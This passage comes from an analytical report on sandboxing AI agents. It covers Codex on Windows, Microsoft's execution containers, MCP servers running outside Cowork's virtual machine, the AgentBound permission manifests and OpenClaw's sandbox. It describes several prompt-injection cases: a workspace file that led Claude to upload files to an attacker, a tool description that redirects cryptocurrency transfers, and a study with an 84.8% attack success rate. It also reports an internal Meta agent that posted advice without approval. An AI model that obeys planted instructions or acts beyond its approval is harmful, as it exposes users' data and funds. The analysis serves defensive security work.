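The missing Windows mechanism can explain the delay, although OpenAI's priorities may have contributed. The company also released its app on the Mac first, and Wiesen doesn't say whether anyone had tried to build a Windows sandbox before he arrived. Perhaps nobody was working on one for part of that time.

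But Windows could already confine programs whose developers had prepared them for it. Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Chrome, has a Windows sandbox that works without administrator rights, but its developers must link a sandbox library into both the controlling program and the one it confines. Google can do that with its own browser, whereas OpenAI can't do it with git, Python and every program that a customer's project might start. The delay arose only because both conditions held: Codex had to run unmodified tools, and Windows offered no ready way to confine them.

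The lack of a suitable operating-system sandbox delayed the first release and made it take a lot of work. The need to support existing tools shaped the limitations that remained after that release, including the broad read access and the option to turn off the private desktop. Company policy is a separate obstacle, because this setup would fail on a laptop that blocks new accounts even if every developer tool worked.

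Anthropic faced the same gap in Windows and was still sending Claude Code users to WSL2 in October 2026, whereas OpenAI had a working design within months. The gap made a native sandbox harder to build, but each company decided whether the Windows market justified the work.

### Microsoft's execution containers

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). An agent's developer writes a policy listing the files and network access a command may have, and Windows enforces it. Process isolation, meant for coding agents, confines a command within the user's own environment. Session isolation runs longer jobs under a separate account, much as OpenAI's elevated sandbox does. Microsoft also planned small virtual machines for riskier work. Wiesen appears in the announcement as OpenAI's representative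 among Microsoft's partners.

MXC provides a way to test whether the delay happened because Windows lacked a sandboxing mechanism. If that was the only obstacle, vendors should be able to switch to MXC and turn it on for everyone.

Process isolation uses AppContainer, the mechanism OpenAI had rejected, but Git no longer has to declare what it needs to access. According to Microsoft's *Create Process in Sandbox*, the documentation for an experimental Windows function, the program that starts a command supplies the folders the command may read or write and, optionally, a proxy. These permissions apply to only one sandbox identity, whereas an integrity label would have opened the project to every low-integrity process.

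The agent runtime still has to specify what each tool needs to access. AppContainer blocks all file access outside the listed folders, including reads, while Codex's usual policy allows reads almost everywhere. MXC's development kit helps by listing folders for the tools on the machine. A later audit mode runs a trusted tool without the sandbox, records what it uses and produces a policy. The recording only covers what the tool did during that run, so a rarely used feature could still fail later.

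The June preview wasn't ready to replace OpenAI's design. In the project's introduction, Microsoft warned developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary, because some policies granted too much access. On Windows, MXC couldn't yet block access to particular paths, which Codex must do to protect `.git` inside a writable project. It also couldn't filter network hosts, although it could send traffic through a proxy. Crabbox is another tool that uses MXC, and its documentation, *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, reports that the newer type of container appeared to be available on standard Windows 11 images but failed when a command ran. Crabbox therefore starts a harmless test sandbox instead of relying on the availability check.

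GitHub (2026) released a preview of local sandboxes built on MXC for its coding agent, Copilot, on the day of Microsoft's announcement. Users had to turn the sandbox on in each session. Anthropic also left Claude Code's sandbox off by default, but Copilot's sandbox and Windows came from the same company, since Microsoft owns GitHub. Caution is reasonable for a preview, so this default is weak evidence about compatibility.

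*Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes on the project, says that Microsoft removed the security warning on 6 October and released the first stable version the next day, when Copilot's local sandboxing also left preview. By then, MXC could also block access to particular paths on Windows. The notes still recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents, because no isolation mechanism changed when Microsoft removed the warning.

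OpenAI's first version of MXC support for Codex appeared on 13 September, according to Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a tracker that reproduces one OpenAI engineer's change descriptions. It refused commands that needed an interactive terminal or Codex's managed network proxy. MXC allows local connections in both directions or not at all, so Codex couldn't let a command connect to a local service while forbidding it to run a server. Five days later, the engineer made Codex allow both by default under MXC. This helps tests that use a local database but gives every sandboxed command more access to the machine.

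On 22 September OpenAI added a setting, off by default, that prefers MXC where Windows supports it. Where MXC isn't available, or the user's settings forbid local servers, Codex uses its older sandbox. If a user explicitly chooses MXC and it fails, Codex doesn't switch to another sandbox. An administrator's rule requiring the elevated sandbox doesn't restrict the use of MXC, so a company that relies on that rule needs to check which sandbox its developers have.

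MXC's process isolation requires Windows 11 version 24H2 or newer, but OpenAI also offers limited support for Windows 10. As long as it does, it has to maintain its own design for older machines. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that this work continued in November. A release on 13 November fixed commands with quoted paths and PowerShell sessions in folders whose parent the sandbox couldn't read. Another, on 18 November, stopped repeated sandbox setup from losing existing file permissions.

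## Local tool servers that run outside the agent's sandbox

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex confine shell commands, but local MCP servers run outside them. A developer can turn on every restriction described so far and still have several third-party programs running with full access to the account. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, originally kept these servers inside its sandbox, but Anthropic later moved them out. Its explanation shows the problems a vendor can face when it starts with the stricter arrangement.

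### How a local server gets its access

Suppose Maria wants an agent to search a folder of contracts. She adds a file-search server to the agent's settings, where the entry is little more than the command that starts the program. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025), the agent runtime launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges JSON messages with it through the server's standard input and output, the channels a command-line program normally uses for text. These messages carry tool lists, tool calls and results.

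Like a test runner, the server inherits Maria's access because the runtime starts it. The server can use that access even when the model hasn't requested anything. A permission prompt before each tool call doesn't prevent this, because the runtime controls only the messages it exchanges with the server.

MCP defines the messages but, as Errico and colleagues point out, doesn't enforce authentication, authorization or access control, which it leaves to the runtime. The MCP registry, which lists community servers, doesn't vet their code. A publisher only has to prove control of a GitHub repository or a web domain. When Errico and colleagues wrote, Slack had no official MCP server, but anyone could install two unofficial packages called `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`.

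A remote server runs on its operator's machines and exchanges the same kind of messages over the internet. It can't open files on Maria's disk, so it can access only what the agent sends it and any online accounts she has connected. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote server can change its behaviour after the user has approved it. With a local server, the user can read the code and stay on one version.

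### What Anthropic moved out of Cowork's virtual machine

Most of Cowork's users aren't programmers, and Anthropic didn't think they should have to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine. The only user files in the virtual machine were those in Cowork's `.claude` folder and the workspace folder the user selected. Passwords and tokens stayed outside, in the computer's own keychain. Because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork, unlike Claude Code, had no outside component that could let a command escape.

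Anthropic first gave up part of this design for reliability, not for compatibility with existing tools. The agent loop, the code that queries the model and starts its tools, ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure during the machine's startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer but kept running Claude's code inside the virtual machine. Claude can now answer the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine doesn't start.

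Anthropic says that the move had "minimal security impact" because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network connections of the code that Claude runs. That is a good argument about Claude's code, but it doesn't cover the loop, which processes documents and tool results that an attacker may have written. A bug in the loop can now expose the user's computer instead of one virtual machine. Anthropic describes three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one, Claude Code ran a command from a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic offers no test or count of attacks to support the word "minimal".

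Anthropic moved the local MCP servers out of the virtual machine separately, and compatibility was a factor in that move. Anthropic gives three reasons. Servers inside the machine were harder to audit. Their dependencies were brittle and caused problems when Anthropic updated the machine. Some servers also had to run outside because they interacted with other programs on the user's computer, such as databases.

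Suppose Maria's MCP server reads orders from a PostgreSQL database on her laptop, at `localhost`. Inside the virtual machine, `localhost` means the virtual machine itself, which has no such database. Anthropic could have forwarded that one port, much as Apache Magpie's gateway forwards selected Docker requests. But another server might need to control a desktop application, and someone would have to build or configure each connection for users who don't know what a port is. Running the servers on the laptop makes all of these cases work, but it also gives Maria's server access to every file she can read, when it needed only one port.

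The virtual machine's limits on files and network traffic no longer apply to these servers. Anthropic says Cowork's tool calls go through proxies that enforce policy and can inspect results before the model reads them. A proxy between the agent and the server can block a bad request or reply, but it can't stop a malicious server from opening a file on its own.

An earlier incident shows why the location of such a proxy matters. An outside researcher reported that a file in the user's workspace could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's API, the interface that programs use to reach Claude. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other workspace files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network allowlist permitted the upload because Cowork needs access to `api.anthropic.com`. Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying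 that machine's session token. An MCP server running directly on the laptop doesn't send its traffic through the virtual machine, so the proxy doesn't restrict it.

Anthropic now treats local servers like any other software a user might install, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. Claude Desktop, its chat application, already worked this way. The policy is consistent with how people use computers, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's reason for building the virtual machine, because someone who can't judge a shell command probably can't judge an MCP server either. People using Cowork at home have no administrator to make that decision for them.

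### Security software that cannot inspect the virtual machine

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to record what programs do and raise an alarm when their behaviour looks like an attack. Companies' security teams evaluating Cowork asked why EDR couldn't monitor the programs inside it. Cowork runs them in a virtual machine, which appears from outside as a single process, so EDR can't inspect them individually.

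Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, which it admits isn't the same as live monitoring. An alert during a theft of files might let a company stop it, while logs can help reconstruct it later. Strong isolation can therefore lead a company to reject the product if its compliance rules require visibility into every endpoint.

Local servers outside the virtual machine are ordinary processes that EDR can monitor. This may be part of what Anthropic meant when it said that servers inside were harder to audit, although it doesn't mention EDR among its reasons for moving them. The code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine, where EDR can't monitor it.

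### A permission manifest for each server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to restrict local servers without rewriting them. Each server comes with a manifest, a JSON file that describes what the server does and lists the kinds of access it needs. The manifest is based on the permissions that Android apps declare. The researchers collected uses of AI agents from earlier papers, mapped them to Android permissions and removed those that make sense only on a phone. They then added desktop functions such as environment variables and the clipboard. The resulting list has fewer than 20 capabilities, including reading files, writing files, running commands and making outgoing connections.

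The manifest for Maria's file-search server would list only the ability to read files. When she first uses the server, she chooses a folder, and AgentBound starts the server in a Docker container that contains that folder and nothing else of hers. If the agent later requests access to an environment variable, AgentBound stops the server because the manifest doesn't include that capability. A server that fetches web pages would instead list outgoing connections, and Maria would approve specific addresses.

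AgentBound installs the server's package inside the container, then restricts the network. It looks up the permitted host names, allows connections to the resulting addresses and blocks everything else. This keeps the server's code unchanged, but the server can lose its connection if a service moves to a new address during a long session. A malicious package could also run an installation script while the network is still open.

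The prototype can restrict access to individual folders, environment variables and network hosts, which account for most of what servers need. Among 296 popular servers, the generated manifests listed outgoing connections for 83.1%, environment variables for 79.6% and reading files for 74.1%. Cameras and microphones are harder to restrict, because a container gets either the whole device or none of it. Finer control over devices, the clipboard, location and notifications would require a trusted companion program outside the container, which the researchers haven't built.

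### What 80.9% accuracy and 0.6 milliseconds measure

A manifest scheme is of little use if people must write thousands of manifests by hand, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them from each server's source code. They started with the 300 servers that had the most GitHub stars in a large directory and could process 296 of them. Generating two sets of manifests, one using their own list of capabilities and one using Android's, cost $99.25.

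They then posted the manifests of the top 96 servers as GitHub issues and asked the developers whether each was correct and complete. The paper reports the replies as percentages, which correspond to these numbers.

| Developer's response | Manifests | Share of the 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as correct and complete | 17 | 17.7% |
| Rejected as inaccurate | 4 | 4.2% |
| Still under discussion | 4 | 4.2% |
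| No response | 71 | 74% |

The 80.9% figure matches 17 acceptances out of the 21 manifests that developers either accepted or rejected, so it isn't a result for 296 servers, or even for 96. Even if those 21 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 58% to 95%, but they came from developers who chose to answer an unsolicited message. Some of those developers may also have approved the manifest after only a glance.

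In a more informative check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%). This overstates the generator's accuracy, because most servers need only a few of the capabilities and each one correctly left out counts as a match. Of the 48 generated manifests, 28 (58%) matched the handwritten ones exactly.

Missing capabilities hurt compatibility because they make a server fail, whereas unnecessary ones give it too much access. According to the paper, 23 of the 29 mismatches were capabilities that the generator had missed. The reported precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 are inconsistent with that count, since more omissions than additions should make recall the lower of the two. None of the experiments ran all 296 servers under their manifests to see which ones still worked, so the paper doesn't establish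 how many popular servers AgentBound would break.

Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. The container added an average of 0.6 ms on a Mac and 0.29 ms on Linux to single operations such as reading a file or fetching a web page. These averages exclude the time to download and install the package. They also exclude startup, which took about 90 to 430 ms longer in the container for the servers tested. A server usually starts once per session, and a single model reply takes longer than any of these delays.

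Getting developers to adopt manifests looks harder. Under AgentBound's plan, developers would review the manifests and distribute them with their servers, but about three-quarters of those contacted didn't reply. This doesn't mean they would refuse, since no major agent required a manifest and they had little reason to spend time on one. Some who did reply had useful objections. One wanted access limited to the exact environment variables the server uses, and others wanted to separate required capabilities from optional ones.

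### Misuse of access that the manifest allows

Bühler and colleagues also ran 14 malicious servers from two public collections. AgentBound blocked the attacks from eight servers and part of the attack from a ninth, which combined several techniques. One of the blocked servers offered Google Maps searches but secretly replaced Google's address with another. The container refused the connection because the server's manifest allowed connections only to Google's host. The researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers by hand during testing, when the attacks were already public. This is easier than writing a manifest for an unfamiliar server.

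The attacks that succeeded didn't need any forbidden access. In one, a server that provided the time had a tool description instructing the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a particular address whenever it used a separate wallet server. Neither server violated its manifest. The wallet server contacted the correct service and made a transfer, but to the wrong recipient, which the manifest couldn't prevent because manifests don't specify who should receive transfers.

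Errico and colleagues also mention an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that secretly sent attackers a copy of every message. Its manifest would have had to let it send email. A narrower permission, such as one that limits recipients to the user's contacts, could help in some cases, but the enforcement program would then have to inspect email as well as network connections.

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents misuse access that they legitimately have. The researchers connected four language models to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing things like cloud systems, databases and email. They inserted malicious instructions, each with a plausible reason, into ordinary tasks. The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, with a rate of 79.05% against agents that wrote a complete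 plan before acting and 90.55% against agents that chose each step as they went. The researchers designed the attacks to persuade and added no defences, so real agents should do better. The servers ran in a container, which protected the researchers' computer but couldn't protect the accounts that the servers had permission to use.

### WebAssembly, containers and existing code

WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, offers tighter control than a container for programs that can use it. A WebAssembly program starts without access to files or the network, while a container starts with a whole Linux environment, and someone has to remove access from it. Through the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), the runtime can give a program access to a particular folder or environment variable.

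The drawback is that someone has to compile the server to WebAssembly or write an adapter for it. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a security scanner that can run tools as WebAssembly or as ordinary processes. Of its 30 test programs, 12 ran directly as WebAssembly, three needed an adapter and 15 ran only as ordinary processes. None of the eight Python programs ran directly. The researchers chose these programs to test the scanner, so the proportions don't describe MCP servers in general. But Bühler and colleagues cite a figure that 93.3% of servers are written in JavaScript or Python, and those servers normally depend on a separate language runtime and many packages.

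For unmodified servers, the scanner starts the program normally and reads its messages. Tan and colleagues say this doesn't provide the same containment and recommend adding Docker or bubblewrap when the server is untrusted. The method with the tighter boundary therefore covers the fewest existing servers.

Containers accept more code because Node.js, Python and their packages can run in them as usual, but each server still takes work to set up. Zhang and colleagues had to supply a download address, setup and start commands, and environment variables for each one. Their software also translated the paths of programs, settings and working folders so that servers could find them inside the container. A vendor might manage this for a few dozen popular servers, but not for every private script that a company has connected to its agent. Like Cowork's virtual machine, a container also has difficulty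 with a server that controls a program on the user's desktop.

Many servers are hard to start even without restrictions. Tan and colleagues tried to run 91 popular MCP-related repositories automatically, mostly as ordinary processes, and completed a basic scan of 35. Of the rest, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start or open a connection, and six failed or timed out during calls. The scan succeeded more often for dedicated MCP servers (28 of 42), while many of the other repositories held libraries or examples. A vendor testing a sandbox against every server would have to solve these problems before it could tell which failures the sandbox had caused.

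### New protocol versions and old servers

In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a new specification with breaking changes. Earlier versions began each connection with a handshake and could keep a session open. In the new version, every request carries its own protocol version and other details, so an operator can spread requests over many copies of a server. Developers had asked for this because it makes large remote services easier to run, but it does little for a file-search server with one user.

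Old servers don't stop working at once. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a client can send a local server a discovery request to find out whether it supports the new version. *MCP 2026-07-28*, a summary by the software company noze, adds that new clients must accept results from older servers even when a newly required field is missing. Deprecated features will keep working for at least 12 months, and the older method of connecting to remote servers will be phased out over a year. This is more orderly than before; according to the protocol's proposal for a deprecation policy, the project added message batching in March 2025 and removed it in the next release, in June, without a transition period.

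Roots, one of the deprecated features, lets a server ask the client which folders to work in. The Agentic AI Foundation tells developers to pass folder paths to tools or put them in the server's settings instead. Neither method alone restricts the server, because a server with inherited access can ignore the path and open other folders.

The security changes in the July announcement concern logins and credentials for remote services. A developer can adopt the whole specification and still ship a local server that has full access to the user's account. The project was able to break compatibility with old code because it offered developers a benefit they wanted, along with updated libraries and migration notes. It made these breaking changes to help remote servers scale, and left each runtime to contain local servers.

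### Microsoft's rules for servers on Windows

Microsoft went further in May 2025, when *Securing the Model Context Protocol* set out conditions for listing in a new Windows registry that agents can use to find MCP servers. To be listed, a server would need a code signature, a package identity that Windows can recognise, and a declaration of the privileges it requires. Its developer would also have to submit its interfaces to security testing and could not change its tool definitions while it ran. Microsoft planned to give developers a private preview that might not yet enforce some of these protections, and promised to turn them on before a broad release.

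By November, Microsoft (2025) was describing a registry that isolates servers by default and sends their messages through a proxy that checks permissions and keeps a log. An isolated server runs in a separate Windows session under its own account. Microsoft says in its preview documentation that the server can't directly reach the user's files, settings, credentials or open windows. It can still use the internet and run programs in its own session.

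Few existing servers meet the conditions. A server must be an `.exe` program with a package identity, registered through MSIX, Microsoft's packaging format for apps. Developers who distribute a Python or JavaScript server as a script must therefore first turn it into a Windows program. Microsoft offers an intermediate step for developers who already have a Windows program. They can create a small package that gives the program an identity, without moving all its files into the package.

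Developers can also package servers as MCP bundles for easy installation. These bundles can't run in the contained session, and by default agents can't find them through the Windows registry. A user can change this default with the "Reduce protections for agent connectors" setting, which Microsoft describes as a feature for testing. The default is stricter than silently exempting incompatible servers, because they stay unavailable until someone accepts the risk.

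But the rules apply only to servers that use the registry. The security company Origin points out that developers don't have to register their servers with Windows. An agent with its own settings file can keep launching an old server directly, with the user's full access. Microsoft can set strict rules partly because they don't affect people who ignore the registry, which also means the rules don't protect those people.

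File permissions are also coarser than in AgentBound. A contained server can request access to folders such as Documents, but the user's approval applies to the app using the server. If Maria allows a document-search server to read her files, a weather server in the same app can read them too and send them over the internet. A server that needs to work in her session, for example to control a program she has open, can't run contained, so its developer has to ship it unpackaged. Maria then has to reduce the protections or start it outside the registry.

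## OpenClaw and its restricted alternatives

Claude Code and Codex leave local tool servers outside the sandbox even when the user turns it on. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, runs all its tools without a sandbox unless the user sets one up. It can, for example, watch a mailbox for vendors' security advisories and send a Telegram message when one mentions a product the user runs (Help Net Security, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, 2026).

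Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, launched OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot at Anthropic's request, then OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Its central program, the Gateway, receives requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, sends them to a language model and runs the tools the model calls.

### Skills and plugins

A skill is a folder of material for one kind of job. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* describes the contents as written instructions, Python scripts and other resources. Users can write their own skills or download them from ClawHub, the project's library. The model reads the instructions and runs any scripts with its ordinary tools, so the scripts have the same access as those tools. The Cloud Security Alliance rates this as a critical threat because a malicious skill could use that access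 to steal data or credentials.

A plugin is a TypeScript module that the Gateway loads into its own process, so it can open any file that the Gateway can, including files that hold credentials. According to the copy of the plugin documentation in openskynet, a fork of OpenClaw, a plugin can add tools for the agent, web addresses that the Gateway answers, background services, and commands that run without the model. GitLab's security advisory of 3 March, *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), confirms that OpenClaw treats plugins as trusted code.

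OpenClaw can put a skill's script in a container because the script runs as a separate command. It can't do the same with a plugin because the plugin is part of the program that starts the containers.

### Defaults and the functions that stop working

OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, documentation from June 2026, says that sandboxing is off by default. This doesn't seem to have changed with version 2.0, released on 30 August. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, says that that version's sandbox for untrusted code is off by default. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarizes a later test in which OpenClaw's own security audit flagged the missing sandbox and the agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace.

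A user who turns on sandboxing can apply it to every session or keep the main chat on the host and sandbox only the others, such as group chats. By default, sandboxed tools run in a Docker container with no network access, no Node.js and a separate workspace instead of the user's files. If the user allows read-only access to the agent's normal workspace, OpenClaw disables the editing tools. The sandboxed browser starts without extensions, so password manager extensions won't load until the user changes a setting. Tools can also run on another machine through SSH or OpenShell, a managed sandbox, but neither supports the sandboxed browser.

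The Gateway and its plugins always stay outside the sandbox, which is why the plugins keep working. OpenClaw is stricter when it uses Codex to run the agent. It disables the user's MCP servers and app-based plugins for any turn that runs in OpenClaw's sandbox, because Codex would start them on the host.

OpenClaw also has an exemption, `tools.elevated`, for commands that have to run on the host. It handles sandbox setup failures inconsistently. If the default container image is missing, the command stops with instructions for building the image. But according to openskynet's copy of the Docker guide, the installation script turns sandboxing off if it can't finish setting it up, so a user who misses the message would unknowingly have no sandbox.

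If the Gateway itself runs in a container, it needs access to the host's Docker service to start sandbox containers, and any plugin in the Gateway can use that access to escape the container.

### A mail skill with and without the sandbox

Suppose Tom runs the servers of a small firm and installs a skill for the advisory job described above. The skill consists of a page of instructions and a Node.js script that logs in to his mail server with a password read from an environment variable. Tom keeps a list of the firm's products in a folder called `inventory`.

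Without a sandbox, the model reads the instructions and sends a request to run the script. The script inherits Tom's access and the Gateway's environment variables, so it finds the password, connects to the server and prints the new messages. The model compares them with the product list, and the Gateway sends the alert through Telegram. Tom only had to supply the password, but the script could also have read his SSH keys.

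If Tom turns on the Docker sandbox for every session, four of the six things the skill depends on stop working.

| What the skill needs | In the default sandbox | What Tom has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Its instructions | OpenClaw copies them into the sandbox | Nothing |
| Node.js | The default image doesn't include it | Build the larger image or a custom one |
| The mail password | Commands don't inherit the host's environment variables | Add the password to the sandbox settings |
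| The mail server | The container has no network | Connect the container to a Docker network |
| The product list | The container can't see the folder | Mount `inventory` as read-only |
| The Telegram alert | The Gateway sends it from the host | Nothing |

None of these changes is hard for someone who knows Docker, but the script fails until Tom has made all of them. Letting the skill install Node.js when the container starts doesn't help, because OpenClaw warns that package installation fails without a network. Another mail skill might use a program that keeps its account settings in `~/.config`. OpenClaw won't mount that folder because it often contains credentials, so Tom would have to copy the settings somewhere else.

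Once the sandbox works, the script can no longer read Tom's SSH keys. But it still has his mail password, and an ordinary Docker network lets it connect to any host. The consultancy Thoughtworks uses email as its main example of what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside. A stranger's message could tell the agent to find password-reset emails in Tom's inbox and forward them, and the sandbox would allow every step.

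An intermediary can keep the password out of the container. Thoughtworks recommends tools such as Gondolin, a small virtual machine in which the agent gets only a placeholder for each API key. Gondolin swaps in the real key when a request leaves the virtual machine. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a preview from Amazon's cloud division that does the same and can also block web requests after the agent has read a file from a customer-data folder. This works for mail services with a web API. For a script that logs in to a traditional mail server, the intermediary would need to support the mail protocol and have rules for what the agent may send.

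Tom could avoid most of this by giving the agent its own mailbox. The password-manager company 1Password describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on a main laptop, then moved it to a separate Mac mini with its own email address, "as if it were a new hire". If Tom subscribes that address to the vendors' advisories, the skill runs unchanged, and a stranger who emails the agent can't steal private mail because the mailbox contains none. However, the agent can't do any job that requires Tom's own inbox.

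### Growth and the cost of changing course

Thoughtworks traces OpenClaw to a WhatsApp connection for a coding agent, to which Steinberger added an open plugin architecture for things like email, calendars and web browsing. It was immediately useful because it worked with the accounts and programs people already had. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* reported more than 85,000 GitHub stars and 11,500 forks in about a week in early 2026. In March, TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* gave a much lower figure of more than 20,000 stars in the first three months, which is probably an undercount. Neither figure measures use, because a star is only a bookmark and someone who stars a project may never install it.

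Torsten Volk, an analyst at Omdia, told TechTarget that OpenClaw began as a proof of concept by one person, Steinberger, who never expected people to use it in production. Volk believes Steinberger therefore optimized it for functionality and easy extension rather than security. His reading of Steinberger's intentions fits the account in Mint's *OpenClaw*, an opinion column, which says that Steinberger built the program mostly by talking to AI coding agents and often published the results without a full review.

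OpenClaw had no installed base in November 2025, so compatibility with existing skills and plugins can't explain the original design, though it could help explain why the default has lasted. The project could adapt skills one at a time by supplying the right container image and settings. Plugins would be harder because they call the Gateway's functions directly. To isolate them, the project would have to replace those calls with messages between processes, decide what each plugin may request, and get outside developers to update their code.

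The OpenClaw project does spend time supporting existing users. In *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, Rudolph (2026) says the project had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, then went nearly seven weeks without one before version 2.0. The developers spent part of the extra time making sure upgrades worked. But the new version also contained about half of the code changes ever merged into OpenClaw, and Rudolph doesn't connect the delay to a sandbox. The delay is therefore weak evidence that compatibility held up security work in particular.

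The project also breaks some compatibility. Version 2.0 moved conversations into a database, and older versions can't show conversations created after the move. The documentation for OpenClaw v2026.10.1 includes migration guides for BlueBubbles and OpenProse, two integrations that the project has removed.

According to the Japanese trade publication @IT's *OpenClawが事実上の「2.0」にアップデート、1.6万PRでAIエージェントを「使う」から「育てる」へ*, version 2.0 lets users limit a session's file access to its workspace, restrict which hosts may receive a protected secret, and check a plugin's source and functions before installing it. These controls are much easier to add than plugin isolation because they apply when a user chooses them or installs something new.

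### NanoClaw and Docker's small virtual machines

Gavriel and Lazer Cohen, two brothers who ran an AI marketing startup, released NanoClaw in February 2026. It runs a stripped-down version of the Claude Code agent in containers, so the agent itself is sandboxed. By mid-March it had 20,000 GitHub stars and 100,000 downloads, according to TechTarget. Downloads are a better measure of use than stars, but one person or an automated build can account for many of them.

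The Cohens then worked with Docker to run NanoClaw in Docker Sandboxes, an experimental feature that puts agents in a small virtual machine on the user's computer. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, argues that ordinary containers don't suit agents. Developers normally build a container image once and don't change it while it runs, but an agent immediately starts installing packages, changing files and starting databases. A virtual machine allows this. Here the virtual machine is both a stronger boundary than a container and more compatible, at least with tools that can run entirely inside it.

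Tom's script would run there unchanged once the agent had installed Node.js. The product list would still have to come from outside through a shared folder, and the password through a setting or an intermediary. A skill that controls a Mac application would stop working unless someone built a bridge to the host. OpenClaw's plugins wouldn't load in NanoClaw, because NanoClaw is a different program and has no OpenClaw Gateway.

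Docker Sandboxes also supports OpenClaw. The whole Gateway runs inside the virtual machine, so plugins should load as before but are now within the sandbox boundary. This closes the largest gap in OpenClaw's own sandbox without requiring plugin developers to change anything. Integrations that depend on the host are still harder to use. OpenClaw can use iMessage only through a Mac, for example, so a Gateway in a Linux virtual machine needs a connection to one.

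### NemoClaw and OpenAI's own agents

In March 2026, TechTarget covered an unconfirmed report that NVIDIA was planning NemoClaw, an agent with security for businesses. The report gave too little detail to determine which OpenClaw integrations would still work in NemoClaw.

OpenAI has closer ties to OpenClaw. It hired Steinberger in February 2026. According to The AI Track's *OpenAI Hires OpenClaw Creator as Agent Race Intensifies*, it also sponsors the project, which moved to a foundation. In November 2026 OpenAI said it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally by combining trusted control services with the Codex sandbox, automatic review, separate agent identities, and monitoring.

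Codex's default rules allow wide read access, which OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* justifies by the needs of compilers and build tools. Unlike in OpenClaw's container, the script in Tom's skill could therefore use the copy of Node.js on his computer and read his product list where it is. The network block would still keep the script from reaching the mail server, so Tom would have to allow the connection, or a trusted service outside the sandbox would have to fetch the mail.

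If OpenAI's internal agents use these defaults, most local tools will work unchanged, but the agents will need permission or an intermediary to reach online services. OpenClaw's plugins are the most likely to stop working. Third-party code that runs inside a trusted control service has to be as trustworthy as the service, so OpenAI would need to review each plugin or run it outside the service.

### Which runtime companies choose

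If users choose the runtime with the most integrations, a vendor that restricts its agent will lose them. OpenClaw's growth among individuals fits this claim, but OpenClaw was also free and famous, so its growth doesn't show how much integrations mattered. Walt Powell, a security executive at the IT company CDW, says in Infosecurity Magazine that developers often install OpenClaw without a formal review. These developers' choices may differ from the ones their employers would make.

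Several employers limited their staff's use of OpenClaw. Thoughtworks restricted it on the systems the company manages, and The AI Track reports that the AI company LangChain barred it from company laptops. According to Mint, a Meta executive told his team that they could lose their jobs for using it on their work laptops, and the research firm Gartner advised companies to block it. Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff against installing it on office devices, although a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission had held an OpenClaw training session for thousands of people a month earlier.

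A company that bans agents with unrestricted access does not necessarily adopt restricted ones instead. Thoughtworks doubts that it can keep its own restriction indefinitely if the unrestricted agents are as productive as their supporters claim.

There is less evidence of companies choosing a restricted alternative. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (March 2026) reported that Perplexity was promoting its agent as a more secure alternative to OpenClaw and that Snowflake had released an agent for office work. It also quoted a description of one rival as doing "90% [of] what OpenClaw does in a 90% more secure way". This shows that sellers expected some customers to give up functions for security, but not how many did. At Meta, an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval, and a colleague who followed the advice exposed sensitive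 data to other staff. A sandbox around the agent's computer wouldn't have prevented this if the agent was allowed to post in the forum.

OpenAI's deployment is the clearest example of a company running such agents under restrictions. But OpenAI is unusual because it makes the sandbox and has engineers who can build any missing intermediaries. Most businesses would have to buy them or do without.

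Gavriel Cohen, who sells a restricted runtime, told TechTarget that businesses will pick an agent they can understand, deploy easily and get value from quickly. He doesn't expect security to decide their choice. If he is right, the four changes Tom had to make could drive more users away from OpenClaw's sandbox than any single integration it breaks.

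## Browser plug-ins in Chrome and add-ons in Firefox

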